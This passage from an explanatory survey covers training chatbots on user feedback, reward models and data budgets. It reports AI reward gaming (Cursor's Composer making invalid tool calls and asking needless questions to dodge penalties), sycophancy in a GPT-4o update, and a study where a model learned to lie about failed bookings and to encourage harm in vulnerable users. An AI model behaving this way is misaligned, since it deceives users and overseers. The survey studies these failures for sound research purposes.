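| RM-Bench, hard pairs | 69.7 | 55.8 | 54.0 |
| PPE, human preferences | 62.5 | 60.6 | 64.2 |
| JudgeBench | 66.0 | 59.7 | 70.2 |

WildReward's clearest advantage is on the hard RM-Bench pairs, which test whether a reward model can ignore length and style. Peng and colleagues think this is because real users complain about answers that are long and wrong. That is plausible, since a user who needs the answer has more reason to notice the error than someone paid to compare two texts. But the comparison doesn't include newer reward models, such as the one from Liu and colleagues.

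Users often complain when a chatbot rightly refuses a request, so Peng and colleagues used a language model to find and correct 572 labels based on such complaints, only about 0.3% of the dataset. In the smaller 4-billion-parameter version, the correction raised accuracy at preferring a refusal when the request was harmful from 28.5% to 90.4%, but lowered accuracy at preferring a helpful answer when it was harmless from 97.0% to 72.0%. The researchers stress the first result, but a developer should check both, because the chatbot may otherwise refuse too much.

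Reward models also did better when trained on comments from ten times as many users, even with the same number of examples. A service with many occasional users may therefore have more useful feedback than one with a few heavy users.

Peng and colleagues then used the reward model to train Llama 3.1 8B on 20,000 prompts. The average over six tests rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when ArmoRM supplied the reward. These gains came from scoring new responses as Llama changed, and the average reached only 58.6 when the team scored a fixed set written before training. Kuaishou's video recommender showed a similar pattern.

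### Why code gives clearer feedback

A user who gets a poor answer about ibuprofen can close the app, but a programmer who gets poor code usually has to fix it because the program still has to work. The editor can record whether the programmer accepted a suggestion, what they changed and whether the code was still there an hour later. These records show what the programmer did with the code, whereas a heart reaction may only mean that the user enjoyed the conversation. They are still imperfect evidence of quality, since people keep code with hidden bugs and delete good code when plans change.

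Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, uses this feedback to update its models several times a day. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Showing too many bad suggestions is distracting, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified version that gives 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

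0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

The model should show a suggestion with a 40% chance of being accepted, because its expected reward is 0.15, and stay silent when the chance is 10%, because the expected reward is then −0.15. A developer who wants a different threshold can replace 0.25 with that threshold and 0.75 with 1 minus that threshold. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's length and on further suggestions elsewhere in the file.

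Cursor's training method updates the model using users' reactions to the model's own suggestions. Once the model has changed, the reactions already collected are to an earlier version's suggestions, so Cursor has to release the new version to collect more. Each cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accepted almost the same number of suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the benefit was fewer interruptions. For example, if the old acceptance rate was 25%, users would reject about 54 suggestions for every 75 they rejected before.

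### Live training of a coding agent

Cursor later applied the method to Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions, converts users' responses into rewards and updates the model. Cursor then tests the new version for signs of decline and releases it if it passes. Developers usually train coding agents in simulated environments, which can reproduce a computer much more easily than the person directing the agent.

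In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Response time also fell by 10.3%, and shorter waits may explain some of the drop in complaints. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error or starting levels, so it is hard to judge how much these changes matter.

Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad rewards. One involved tool calls, which agents make to read files or run commands. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so the model learned to make one on tasks it was likely to fail, and the failure never counted. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

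The second problem came from rewarding edits. Composer could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking the user a clarifying question instead. If a good edit earns 1, a bad one −1 and a question 0, asking earns more on average whenever the edit has less than a 50% chance of being good, however clear the request was. A reward of zero for doing nothing had kept Tab usefully quiet, but it let Composer avoid difficult work. Cursor noticed that the share of responses with edits was falling sharply and changed the reward to stabilise it.

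Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training because real users have work to finish, so each attempt becomes something like a bug report. This argument is fair for broken tool calls, because they help no one. It is less convincing where users reward the wrong behaviour, as they did with Meta's affectionate goodbyes. In both of Composer's cases, counting how often the model took each kind of action would reveal the problem, so developers should track these counts from the first release.

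Most users respond to a Composer edit within an hour. As agents take on longer jobs, Cursor expects feedback to become less frequent but clearer, because the user will judge a finished result instead of a single edit.

### Imitating the code users keep

Whether a user accepts or rejects a suggestion indicates how good it was, but the user's correction also shows what the model should have written. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on these corrections from CodeBuddy, a coding assistant from the Chinese company Tencent. When the assistant makes a suggestion, their system records the code before and after the cursor. Once the programmer moves to another file or changes the surrounding code, the system saves whatever is now between those two pieces of code.

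That text is often much longer than one useful suggestion, so a language model cuts it down to the next logical piece. Another check removes invalid code, malicious patterns, passwords and personal data. The team also included cases where the right response was no suggestion, about one for every ten cases with code. With too many of these, the trained model became too reluctant to suggest anything.

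The main training set had 50,000 examples. CodeBuddy's 10,000 daily users at Tencent Cloud each made an average of 273 requests a day, so the training set was less than 2% the size of a single day's requests. The baseline was a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on conventional human-written data.

| Users and measure | Baseline | After Echo |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent Cloud staff, suggestions accepted | 25.7% | 35.7% |
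| Tencent Cloud staff, share of code written by AI | 35.2% | 38.3% |
| External users, suggestions accepted | 25.0% | 37.6% |
| External users, share of code written by AI | 36.1% | 40.6% |

Acceptance rose much more than the share of code written by AI. As with Tab, part of that rise may come from withholding poor suggestions, so the share of code is a better guide to how much work the assistant saves. The staff figures also come from successive versions over five months, during which the team changed several parts of the process, so they isolate the effect of users' corrections less well than a single A/B test would.

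The results for external users are encouraging because the training data came from Tencent's own staff, so a company may be able to improve a product for customers without collecting their code. More data also seems to help. In a separate Python test, scores improved as the team went from 30,000 to 200,000 examples, with no sign of levelling off, although the scores measured similarity to reference code, not whether the code worked.

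The code a programmer leaves behind may be a quick fix, and Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't yet reliably distinguish quick fixes from good solutions. They also want stronger protection for users' proprietary code. A filter can recognise a password by its format, but not a confidential pricing formula, which looks like any other code.

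## Detecting damage when a model is trained for approval or engagement

Unlike a programmer whose code breaks, someone who takes flattering or harmful advice from a chatbot may never connect it with what happens later, and may even have given the answer a thumbs up. A developer that trains on approval or engagement therefore needs other evidence that the model is getting better.

### Meta's 15 versions

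Meta's AI characters are the best-documented example, because Nie and colleagues used both annotators' preferences and users' behaviour in one system and published results for each version. Meta developed V1 to V7 before the public launch in July 2024 and released V8 to V15 over the next eight months. It ran a seven-day A/B test of each of these later versions against the model then in use.

The tests measured engagement in two ways. Breadth is the average share of days on which a user engaged with the characters. Depth is the amount of engagement per user, such as messages sent, among users who engaged at all. Depth can mislead on its own. If half of a service's users send 10 messages a week and the other half send 30, the average is 20. If all the lighter users leave, the average rises to 30, although nobody is sending more. Breadth would fall, so it makes sense to read the two measures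 together.

The last two columns of the table show how often a reward model scored the new version's responses higher than the old version's. User traffic is conversations with the public, and internal traffic is conversations with staff and contractors.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
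| V9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| V10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| V11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| V12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| V13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| V14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| V15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Nie and colleagues count seven of the eight releases as improvements on both measures. In their figures, only six releases improved on both, because breadth fell slightly in V8 and depth fell in V12, though V8's fall was well within the margin of error. Some of the gains also came from new features. For example, letting users ask a character for pictures raised breadth by about 1.7%, which is all of V9's gain.

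Instruction following improved a great deal over the project. On IFEval, a test whose instructions a program can check, the score rose from 59.2% for V2 to 84.8% for V7. The standard Llama model of the same size scores 87.5%, so the characters were only catching up with an ordinary assistant. They fell further behind in coding. On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, the standard model scores 86.0%, V7 scored 66.6% and V14 scored 55.8%, even though V14 had the largest gain in breadth. Weaker coding hardly matters for a fictional character, but it would for a general assistant, and the engagement figures did not show it.

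### How version 12 went wrong

V12 had the highest win rate on user traffic but the worst results with users. On internal traffic, the reward model scored its responses above the previous version's only 43.7% of the time. Nie and colleagues concluded that V12 had overfitted and that its responses were too unusual for the reward model to score reliably.

The team now aims for a win rate of about 60% and treats anything above 65% as a warning. The table gives only weak support for that limit, since V11 and V14 both exceeded it and were among the most successful releases. V12 stands out more clearly for the gap between its two win rates, which was 27 points, compared with 11 for V14 and less than 6 for every other version. One failure in eight releases can't establish a threshold, but a gap that large is a good reason to delay a release.

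The reward model had also overrated new versions before the launch. For V2 to V7, it scored the new version higher 54% to 58% of the time, while people comparing the same two versions preferred the new one 50% to 53% of the time. On average, the lead it gave the new version was about five times the lead people gave it. Nie and colleagues report no such human comparisons after V7, so V12 apparently reached users without one.

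Reward models also go out of date as the chat model changes. One that Meta trained on labels up to September 2024 predicted 72.5% of annotators' choices in September's data, but only 57.2% in October's and 55.8% in November's, where guessing would score 50%. Adding each new batch of labels to the training data brought the accuracy back up.

### Four biases in users' reactions

Meta trained models to predict five user reactions, such as a thumbs up or another message, and the models had four biases.

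| Bias | What users do | What the predictor gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed feedback | They ignore an early clarifying question and give the thumbs up to the final answer | It favours long answers over clarifying questions |
| Endings | They often give a thumbs up as they leave, when thanks and "good night" are common | It favours flattery and farewells |
| Uneven ratios | They react more positively in some kinds of conversation than in others | It scores the kind of conversation instead of the response |
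| Earlier turns | They show their mood in earlier messages | It gives that mood too much weight and the latest response too little |

The bias towards endings is consistent with the repeated goodbyes in Meta's experiment with love reactions. The bias against clarifying questions is the opposite of what happened with Cursor's Composer, which avoided risky edits by asking too many clarifying questions.

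Because of these biases and the failure of V12, Nie and colleagues kept annotators' preferences as the main reward. The team can choose which responses annotators compare and what question they answer. The predictors for thumbs up and further messages only help to select training examples. The model writes several responses to a real prompt, and the team ranks them and fine-tunes on the best. A biased predictor does less damage this way because it can only choose among responses that a current model already writes. In reinforcement learning, it can push the model further towards its bias with each update.

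Correcting the reward doesn't always remove a bias. In one experiment, the team deleted all emojis from responses before the reward model scored them, so emojis could not affect the score. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the model was copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation. The team now cleans the training prompts as well.

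Prompt selection can also cause problems. The team first looked for difficult prompts by picking those with the lowest reward scores. Long conversations tend to score low whatever their quality, so role-play and romance ended up with four times their normal share. The team got better results by picking prompts where the model's own responses varied most in score.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

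In a more public failure, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller explanation. The company trains its models on several rewards at once, such as for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

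Two changes to a model's reward can each pass their own tests but fail in combination. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If each change alone gives approval 20% of the weight, the frank answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If both changes together give approval 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68.

The results of OpenAI's usual behaviour tests were generally good, but none of the tests it required before a release measured sycophancy. The A/B test results were also good, because the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Like Meta's live test of love reactions, this test measured the same kind of reaction that the training had rewarded. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI released the update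 anyway because users had reacted well, and later described this as "the wrong call".

By Sunday 27 April, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began a roughly 24-hour process of restoring the previous version on Monday. In its first account, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It then promised to add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, and block launches over problems such as deception or a bad personality, even when A/B results look good. It also planned a trial phase for users who volunteered to try a model before release.

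OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no figures, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the change came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and how much came from the rest of the update.

### Simulated users who reward harm

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested how far this kind of training could change a model's behaviour. The team took an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had already been through safety training and trained it over several rounds on ratings of its answers. Other language models played the users and gave the ratings.

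| Conversation | What earned a good rating | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Supporting the user's wish to do something harmful, such as taking drugs | Encourage it |
| Booking a ticket | Not mentioning that the booking tool had failed | Claim that the booking had succeeded |
| Advice on trying something risky | The user trying it and having a good experience | Leave out the dangers |
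| Political questions | Agreeing with the user | Agree even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned it too.

In these first tests, every simulated user rewarded the bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy-style conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy test with only 2% of users rewarding it. The model learned to encourage those users and gave the others appropriate advice. It used descriptions of the users' characters to tell the two groups apart, even when the descriptions didn't call anyone gullible.

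This kind of harm barely affects an average. Suppose one conversation in 200 involves a dangerous temptation and 2% of the people in those conversations are vulnerable. The harmful answer then appears in one conversation in 10,000, and a random sample of 1,000 would contain no examples about 90% of the time. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also failed to detect the harm when 2% of users were vulnerable, with the model scoring the same after training as before.

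The obvious remedies only partly worked. Adding safety examples improved scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce harm in therapy-style talk, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. The team also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the lies, but the model learned to talk users out of travelling instead, for example by questioning the weather at their destination. Reading the model's reasoning was not a reliable check either, because the model usually justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

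These experiments show that a model can learn through training to identify and exploit such users, if they exist and rate answers in this way. The experiments don't measure how common such users are, because the researchers' instructions determined what the simulated users rewarded. The conversations were only one or two turns long, and the descriptions made vulnerable users easier to spot than they might be in real life. Williams and colleagues call their set-up for risky advice unrealistic, but argue that a small minority of real users could plausibly reward harmful answers. Testing this on real people by repeatedly releasing a manipulative model would be hard to justify.

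The simulations give another reason to prefer paid annotators. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its response, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. In a live conversation, the user's messages show what that person wants to hear.

### What agreeable chatbots do to people

The evidence from real people is better for milder effects. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done. It used 2,000 posts by people whom readers of a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases.

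The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 participants spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed their actions or didn't.

| Measure | Change with the agreeable chatbot |
|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −10% |
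| Rating of the chatbot's responses | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again | +13% |

The first change is about one point on a seven-point scale, and the second is about half a point. In letters to the other person, 50% of participants who had seen agreeable responses apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest. Telling participants that a response came from an AI made them trust it less, but didn't reduce its effect on them.

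A developer that rewarded either ratings or return visits would therefore push its model towards the agreeable version.

The experiments had no neutral chatbot, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from the critical chatbot making people doubt themselves. More willingness to apologise may not always have been better in the conflicts that participants brought. The experiments covered a single session and mostly measured what people said they would do. The models were from 2025 or earlier.

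Evidence on longer use is weaker. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI cites a four-week trial of ChatGPT by the MIT Media Lab in 2025. People who used it for longer each day were lonelier, socialised less and depended more on the chatbot. People who are already lonely may use a chatbot more, so this comparison doesn't show that the extra use harmed them.

### The state lawsuits against OpenAI

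Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states filed separate suits on 14 October. The Florida Attorney General calls sycophancy a design feature and alleges that OpenAI made ChatGPT act like a friend to encourage use. According to ArcaMax, the alleged motive is that agreeing with users keeps them talking, which produces more data and makes them more likely to buy. The eight states similarly argue that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

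OpenAI replied that it has built protections for young users that many competitors lack, including parental controls and break reminders. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that the company also said teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information, building skills or productivity.

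The GPT-4o episode supports the states' claim that training on approval can produce sycophancy. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI wanted sycophancy, since the company withdrew the update within days. But OpenAI's figure for the average time teenagers spend on ChatGPT each day doesn't rule out serious harm to a few of them. If 95% of teenagers spent 10 minutes a day on ChatGPT and 5% spent 100 minutes, the average would be 14.5 minutes.

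### Checks a developer can run

Blind comparisons by people who didn't label the training data remain the basic check before a release, and several people should judge each pair. When Nie and colleagues tested a reward model against one randomly chosen annotator's label per pair, training seemed to raise its accuracy by only about 1 point. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, accuracy rose by 4 points. A test too noisy to detect an improvement would also miss a decline of the same size. Raters should also see enough of the conversation to judge whether an answer was good for the user, because a flattering reply can look harmless on its own.

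A second reward model is a more useful check if it is trained on different people's labels or different traffic. If the training reward keeps rising while the second model's score falls, as happened with V12, the developer should stop training and have people read the responses on which the two scores disagree. Developers can also count how often a chatbot agrees, refuses or says goodbye, just as counting actions revealed that Composer was avoiding edits.

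Some harm takes longer than a seven-day test to appear. To detect it, a developer can leave a small random group on the old version for several months and compare complaints, cancellations and return visits between the two versions. Return visits are hard to interpret, because people come back to a chatbot they depend on as well as to one that helps them. The developer can also send users a short survey a week after they get advice, asking whether it worked out. Some outcomes can be checked against records, such as whether the ticket exists in the airline's system.

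Evaluations should report results for separate groups as well as averages. Meta's V13 raised engagement depth by 19.4%, but it answered in the right language only 62% of the time for Hindi and 58% for Spanish. Two versions later, those figures were 86% and 98%.

Developers can easily detect a user's language, but identifying lonely or suicidal users would mean inferring very private things from their chats. Testers can play such users instead. The Florida Attorney General cites work by the psychiatrist Andrew Clark, who tested chatbots with cases of distressed teenagers. In 90% of the tests, the chatbots supported a depressed girl's plan to stay in her bedroom for a month without human contact. A developer can also send the same request with different descriptions of the user and compare the answers. If reviewers find no harmful answers in 300 varied conversations of one kind, the true rate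 of harmful answers in conversations like those is probably below 1%.

The developer should decide before testing which results will block a release and who can enforce the block. OpenAI's testers had noticed that something was wrong with GPT-4o, but the company had no rule that gave their doubts more weight than a good A/B test.

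## Comparing costs and dividing a budget

Developers pay for expert reviewers and long A/B tests from the same budget as the training data. The table compares what each source costs them, using prices from earlier sections and a few new ones.

| | Web text | Licensed text | Preference labels | Expert tasks | User feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit price | Usually nothing | $5,000 a book; up to about $60 million a year for an archive | $0.10 to over $10 from a person, about 1 cent from a model | Mostly $200–2,000 | Nothing extra per event |
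| Fixed cost | Crawling and cleaning, legal risk | Negotiation, checking rights | Guidelines, finding and training raters | About $20,000 for a copy of a website | A service that people use |
| Recurring cost | New crawls | Yearly fees | New labels as the model changes | Harder tasks, computing for each attempt | Privacy work, A/B tests |
| Volume needed | Trillions of tokens | A few titles to a whole archive | Thousands to tens of thousands | Hundreds to thousands | Up to 100 million messages |
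| Noise | High | Low, but with gaps | Raters agree about 73–80% of the time | Low if the checker is sound | High, and biased towards pleasing answers |
| Ageing | Slow for settled facts, fast for news | The same | Months | Until models can do the task | Months |
| Can a rival buy it? | Mostly | Usually, as few licences are exclusive | It can commission similar ones | Yes, unless the buyer pays for exclusivity | Rarely |

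### Where the price gaps come from

A human preference label costs roughly what the rater's time costs. The evaluators in *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) took just under a minute to judge an item and about five more minutes to explain their reasons. Zhang and colleagues report annotator rates of $28 to $90 an hour for their five-country dataset. At those rates, a one-minute judgment costs $0.47 to $1.50, and a 12-minute one, like those in *Cheems*, costs $5.60 to $18. These figures are broadly consistent with *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which gives a 2026 price of $1 to over $10 per human label. Quicker or easier judgments cost less. Liu and colleagues estimate $0.10 to $0.70 a pair, and *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports about $0.08 a label for spotting hate speech in TikTok comments.

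In Mechanize's example, a $1,000 expert task is used for 320 attempts, so it costs about $3 per scored attempt, excluding compute, even though the task itself costs hundreds of times more than a label. A rubric also scores each attempt on many points, which may be why *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) reports substantial gains from modest amounts of data. Recordings without a checker are much cheaper to make. *OpenCUA* (2025) describes 22,000 demonstrations of people using ordinary software, with reasoning added by a model, that cost about $32,000 in total, or $1.45 each.

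Simulated software, such as a copy of a website, is a fixed cost, so the cost per task depends on how many tasks use it. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds of website copies. Barber and Denain say that one simulated spreadsheet program might support hundreds of tasks. A $20,000 website copy used for 200 tasks adds $100 to the cost of each.

User feedback is free only if the company would have run the service anyway. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas describe free chatbots as an exchange in which users get the service and the company gets rights to their data. If answering a message costs a tenth of a cent, a service that collects one heart per thousand messages spends $1 per heart, about the price of a paid label.

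The sources also lose value at different speeds. A pharmacology textbook stays useful for years, while one of Meta's reward models was not much better than guessing on labels collected a month later. The newsletter writer andersonbcdefg argues that expert tasks lose their value once models have the skill, because models can then produce similar data cheaply.

### What one source can't replace

If a model has never learned that ibuprofen can weaken an ACE inhibitor, its answers will probably leave that out. Users may still be satisfied, and logs from even a million satisfied users wouldn't contain the missing fact. More web text, even a fiftieth pharmacology textbook, won't show whether people prefer an answer that starts with a plain "no" or one that explains the risk first.

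Data that looks similar to paid preference labels may still be a poor substitute for them. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) tested a dataset based on Reddit votes, which treats one comment as preferred over another on the same post if it was written later but scored higher. All three models they trained on it did worse than before training, and filtering didn't fix the problem. Votes partly reward jokes and visibility, and forum comments don't read like an assistant's answers.

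Demonstrations and preference labels can partly replace each other. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, compared splits between the two in over 1,000 training runs. Below 1,000 examples, demonstrations alone worked best. With more examples, a larger share of preference labels gave better results. But training on preference labels alone barely improved mathematics scores, because the base model often gave answers without any working. Using less than a tenth of the examples as demonstrations solved this and raised scores by 15–20%.

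A poor split can waste a lot of data. On three of four tasks, 5,000 examples with a quarter as demonstrations did as well as 20,000 with three quarters as demonstrations. By contrast, Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, found that the exact split hardly matters. On most tasks, splits across 55–75% of the possible range scored within 10% of the best. The results are compatible because returns diminish, so gaining the last few percent can take several times as much data.

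Wang, Verma and colleagues suggest trying five splits on a small model and choosing the middle of the range that comes within 5% of the best result. In their tests, this choice also came within 5% of the best on a larger model 94% of the time.

### Human or synthetic labels for the same money

Banerjee and colleagues also compared human and synthetic preference pairs at equal cost. They assumed a human label cost $1.30, based on what an earlier project paid crowd workers. A synthetic pair, with answers from a small model and a label from a larger one, cost 1 to 2 cents. $1,000 therefore bought 769 human pairs or about 98,000 synthetic pairs for helpfulness.

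Synthetic preference pairs produced most of their benefit within a few hundred dollars. Human pairs from HelpSteer3 barely helped until spending reached $13,000, when they overtook the synthetic pairs for two of the three models. On summaries, human pairs never caught up. Splitting $13,000 between the two kinds didn't help. Llama's summaries beat the reference 52–56% of the time when it was trained on a mix, compared with 59% for human data alone and 72% for the best synthetic result.

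More synthetic data can also make a model worse. When the synthetic budget for Olmo 3 rose to $1,000, its win rate on helpfulness fell from 88% to 79%, and the share of answers that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. A developer can count such answers cheaply at every checkpoint.

These results don't isolate the value of human judgments, because the team also trained each model to imitate the preferred answers, and the synthetic answers came from a model already trained to act as an assistant. The human-labelled summaries also dated from 2020, and a language model judged the results. The experiment is stronger evidence that imitating a competent assistant is cheap than that human labels are poor value. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes synthetic preferences as low in noise but high in bias, and buying more labels from the same judge won't remove its bias.

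### What it would cost to write the corpus again

In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, Kandpal and Raffel (2025) estimated what it would cost to pay people to write the training text of 64 models released between 2016 and 2024. They assumed that people write 30 words a minute, which leaves almost no time to think, and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. This comes to $2.14 per thousand words.

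Even at that rate, the text for every model would have cost at least ten times as much as the training. The ratio was about 300 for GPT-4 and 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3. For Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens, the same rate gives about $9.5 billion, compared with $2.75 million for computing. The ratio also depends on computing costs, so a developer that halves its computing bill doubles the ratio without using any more text.

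The assumptions are deliberately low. Under them, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would be worth $85,560, but its 15th edition cost $32 million to produce, excluding printing. Even so, Kandpal and Raffel found that the estimated cost exceeded a tenth of annual revenue for eight of ten developers, and exceeded their entire annual revenue for three.

This is a replacement cost, meaning what it would take to produce the text again. A market price is what a buyer and seller agree on, and marginal value is how much the model improves when the developer adds the text. For one 100,000-word book, they can be very far apart:

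| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Replacement cost at Kandpal and Raffel's rate | $214 |
| Replacement cost at the *Britannica*'s cost per word | $80,000 |
| Market price in the HarperCollins deal | $5,000 |
| Marginal value in a corpus of 5.9 trillion tokens | Usually too small to measure |

Replacement cost is a reasonable estimate of the work that went into a corpus, but a poor guide to what a buyer should pay. The right price could be lower, because the author has already written the book and the buyer may own ten like it. The only manual for a rare machine, however, could be worth far more than $5,000 to someone building a repair assistant.

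Kandpal and Raffel argue that developers should pay the writers, perhaps through royalties, because few companies could afford to pay the full sum upfront. They also give the main counterargument, that a programmer who learns from a blog post and gets a raise owes the blogger nothing. This counterargument applies to whether developers owe the writers money, not to the estimate of the work involved.

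### Dividing money between data and computing

A developer that finds text expensive can buy less of it and train on it more times. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, give a formula for this trade-off. It predicts a model's error from a quantity *h*:

*h* = *a*/*N*ᵅ + *b*/*T*ᵝ + *cN*ᵞ/*D*ᵟ

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* the number of distinct tokens and *T* the number of tokens seen in training, including repeats. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to experiments. The first term falls as the model gets bigger, and the second as it trains for longer. The third rises when the model is large relative to the amount of distinct text, because it can memorise the text instead of learning general patterns. The predicted error is as low as it can go when *h* is zero, and rises to that of a model that has learned nothing when *h* is very large.

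The developer's data cost depends on *D*, and its computing cost depends on *N* times *T*. The best division of the budget is the one where an extra dollar would reduce the error equally whether spent on data or computing. Bryant and Liu calculated this division for one fixed budget at different data prices. The dollar prices below are converted using Olmo 3's computing costs, roughly 500 quadrillion operations per dollar.

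| Their label for the data | Price per million tokens | Parameters | Distinct tokens | Passes | Share of budget on data | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | $0.02 | 4.4 billion | 120 billion | 2.7 | 12% | 2.14 |
| Licensed text | $2 | 1.2 billion | 6.3 billion | 80 | 63% | 2.30 |
| Expert or simulated data | $20 | 210 million | 860 million | 1,250 | 86% | 2.66 |

A thousandfold rise in the relative price of data increases its share of the budget from 12% to 86%. The resulting model is also worse, typically giving the right token a probability of about 7% instead of about 12%.

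These percentages are only illustrative. Bryant and Liu took some constants from earlier work on language models and chose the memorisation constants so that memorisation would matter at this scale. Their own experiments used small models and about 206 processor-hours, on handwritten digits, small photographs, fluid flow and simple stories. The formula predicted larger runs well and had the lowest error in 16 of 18 comparisons with other formulas, but this evidence is not enough to justify planning for 1,250 passes. HarperCollins' price is also about $38,000 per million tokens, far above anything in the table. The general pattern, that more expensive data favours buying less, repeating it more and training a smaller model, is more reliable than the exact numbers.

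In post-training, the split between computing and data costs depends on the method. Wang, Verma and colleagues put computing at $0.00002 to $0.0003 per example for models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, compared with $0.50 to $1 for human annotation, so data makes up almost the whole cost. With graded tasks, computing can cost more than data for a large model. Mechanize estimates $2,400 in computing per task, which is more than most tasks cost. A small model's output costs 8 cents per million tokens in Banerjee and colleagues' figures, instead of $15, which would reduce the computing cost to about $13 per task.

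### A budget for a specialist model

Suppose a small company wants a model that answers pharmacists' questions about drug interactions. It has $50,000 for data and computing, excluding its engineers' salaries, and starts from an open model with 8 billion parameters. Pharmacists charge $100 an hour, within the $50 to $200 that andersonbcdefg gives for expert work. The company first has pharmacists write a test and mark the model's answers. The model identifies the right interaction 85% of the time, but its answers make the advice hard to find or leave out a necessary question about kidney disease.

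| Purchase | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions, kept out of training | 400 at 15 minutes each | $10,000 |
| Demonstrations | 600 at 30 minutes each | $30,000 |
| Synthetic preference pairs | 40,000 at 1 cent each | $400 |
| Expert check of a random sample of those pairs | 300 at 5 minutes each | $2,500 |
| Expert comparisons of the trained model's answers | 720 at 5 minutes each | $6,000 |
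| Computing | About 80 runs at $12 each | $1,000 |
| Total | | $49,900 |

The company spends most of the money on demonstrations because they are the most effective data in small quantities. It buys few human labels because synthetic labels provide most of the same benefit for a few hundred dollars. It buys no text because most of the facts are already in the model, and it can't use behaviour data because it has no users yet.

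It could instead pretrain its own small model. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) reports that mixing 1–5% specialist text into pretraining works better than adding it only at the end, especially for subjects far from ordinary web text. A specialist model with 1 billion parameters costs more to pretrain than one with 3 billion costs to adapt, but it is cheaper to run. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token and answering takes two. The smaller model therefore has to generate one and a half times as many tokens as it trained on before the savings cover the cost of pretraining. If it trained on 200 billion tokens, that means 600 million answers of 500 tokens each, far too many for a pharmacists' service.

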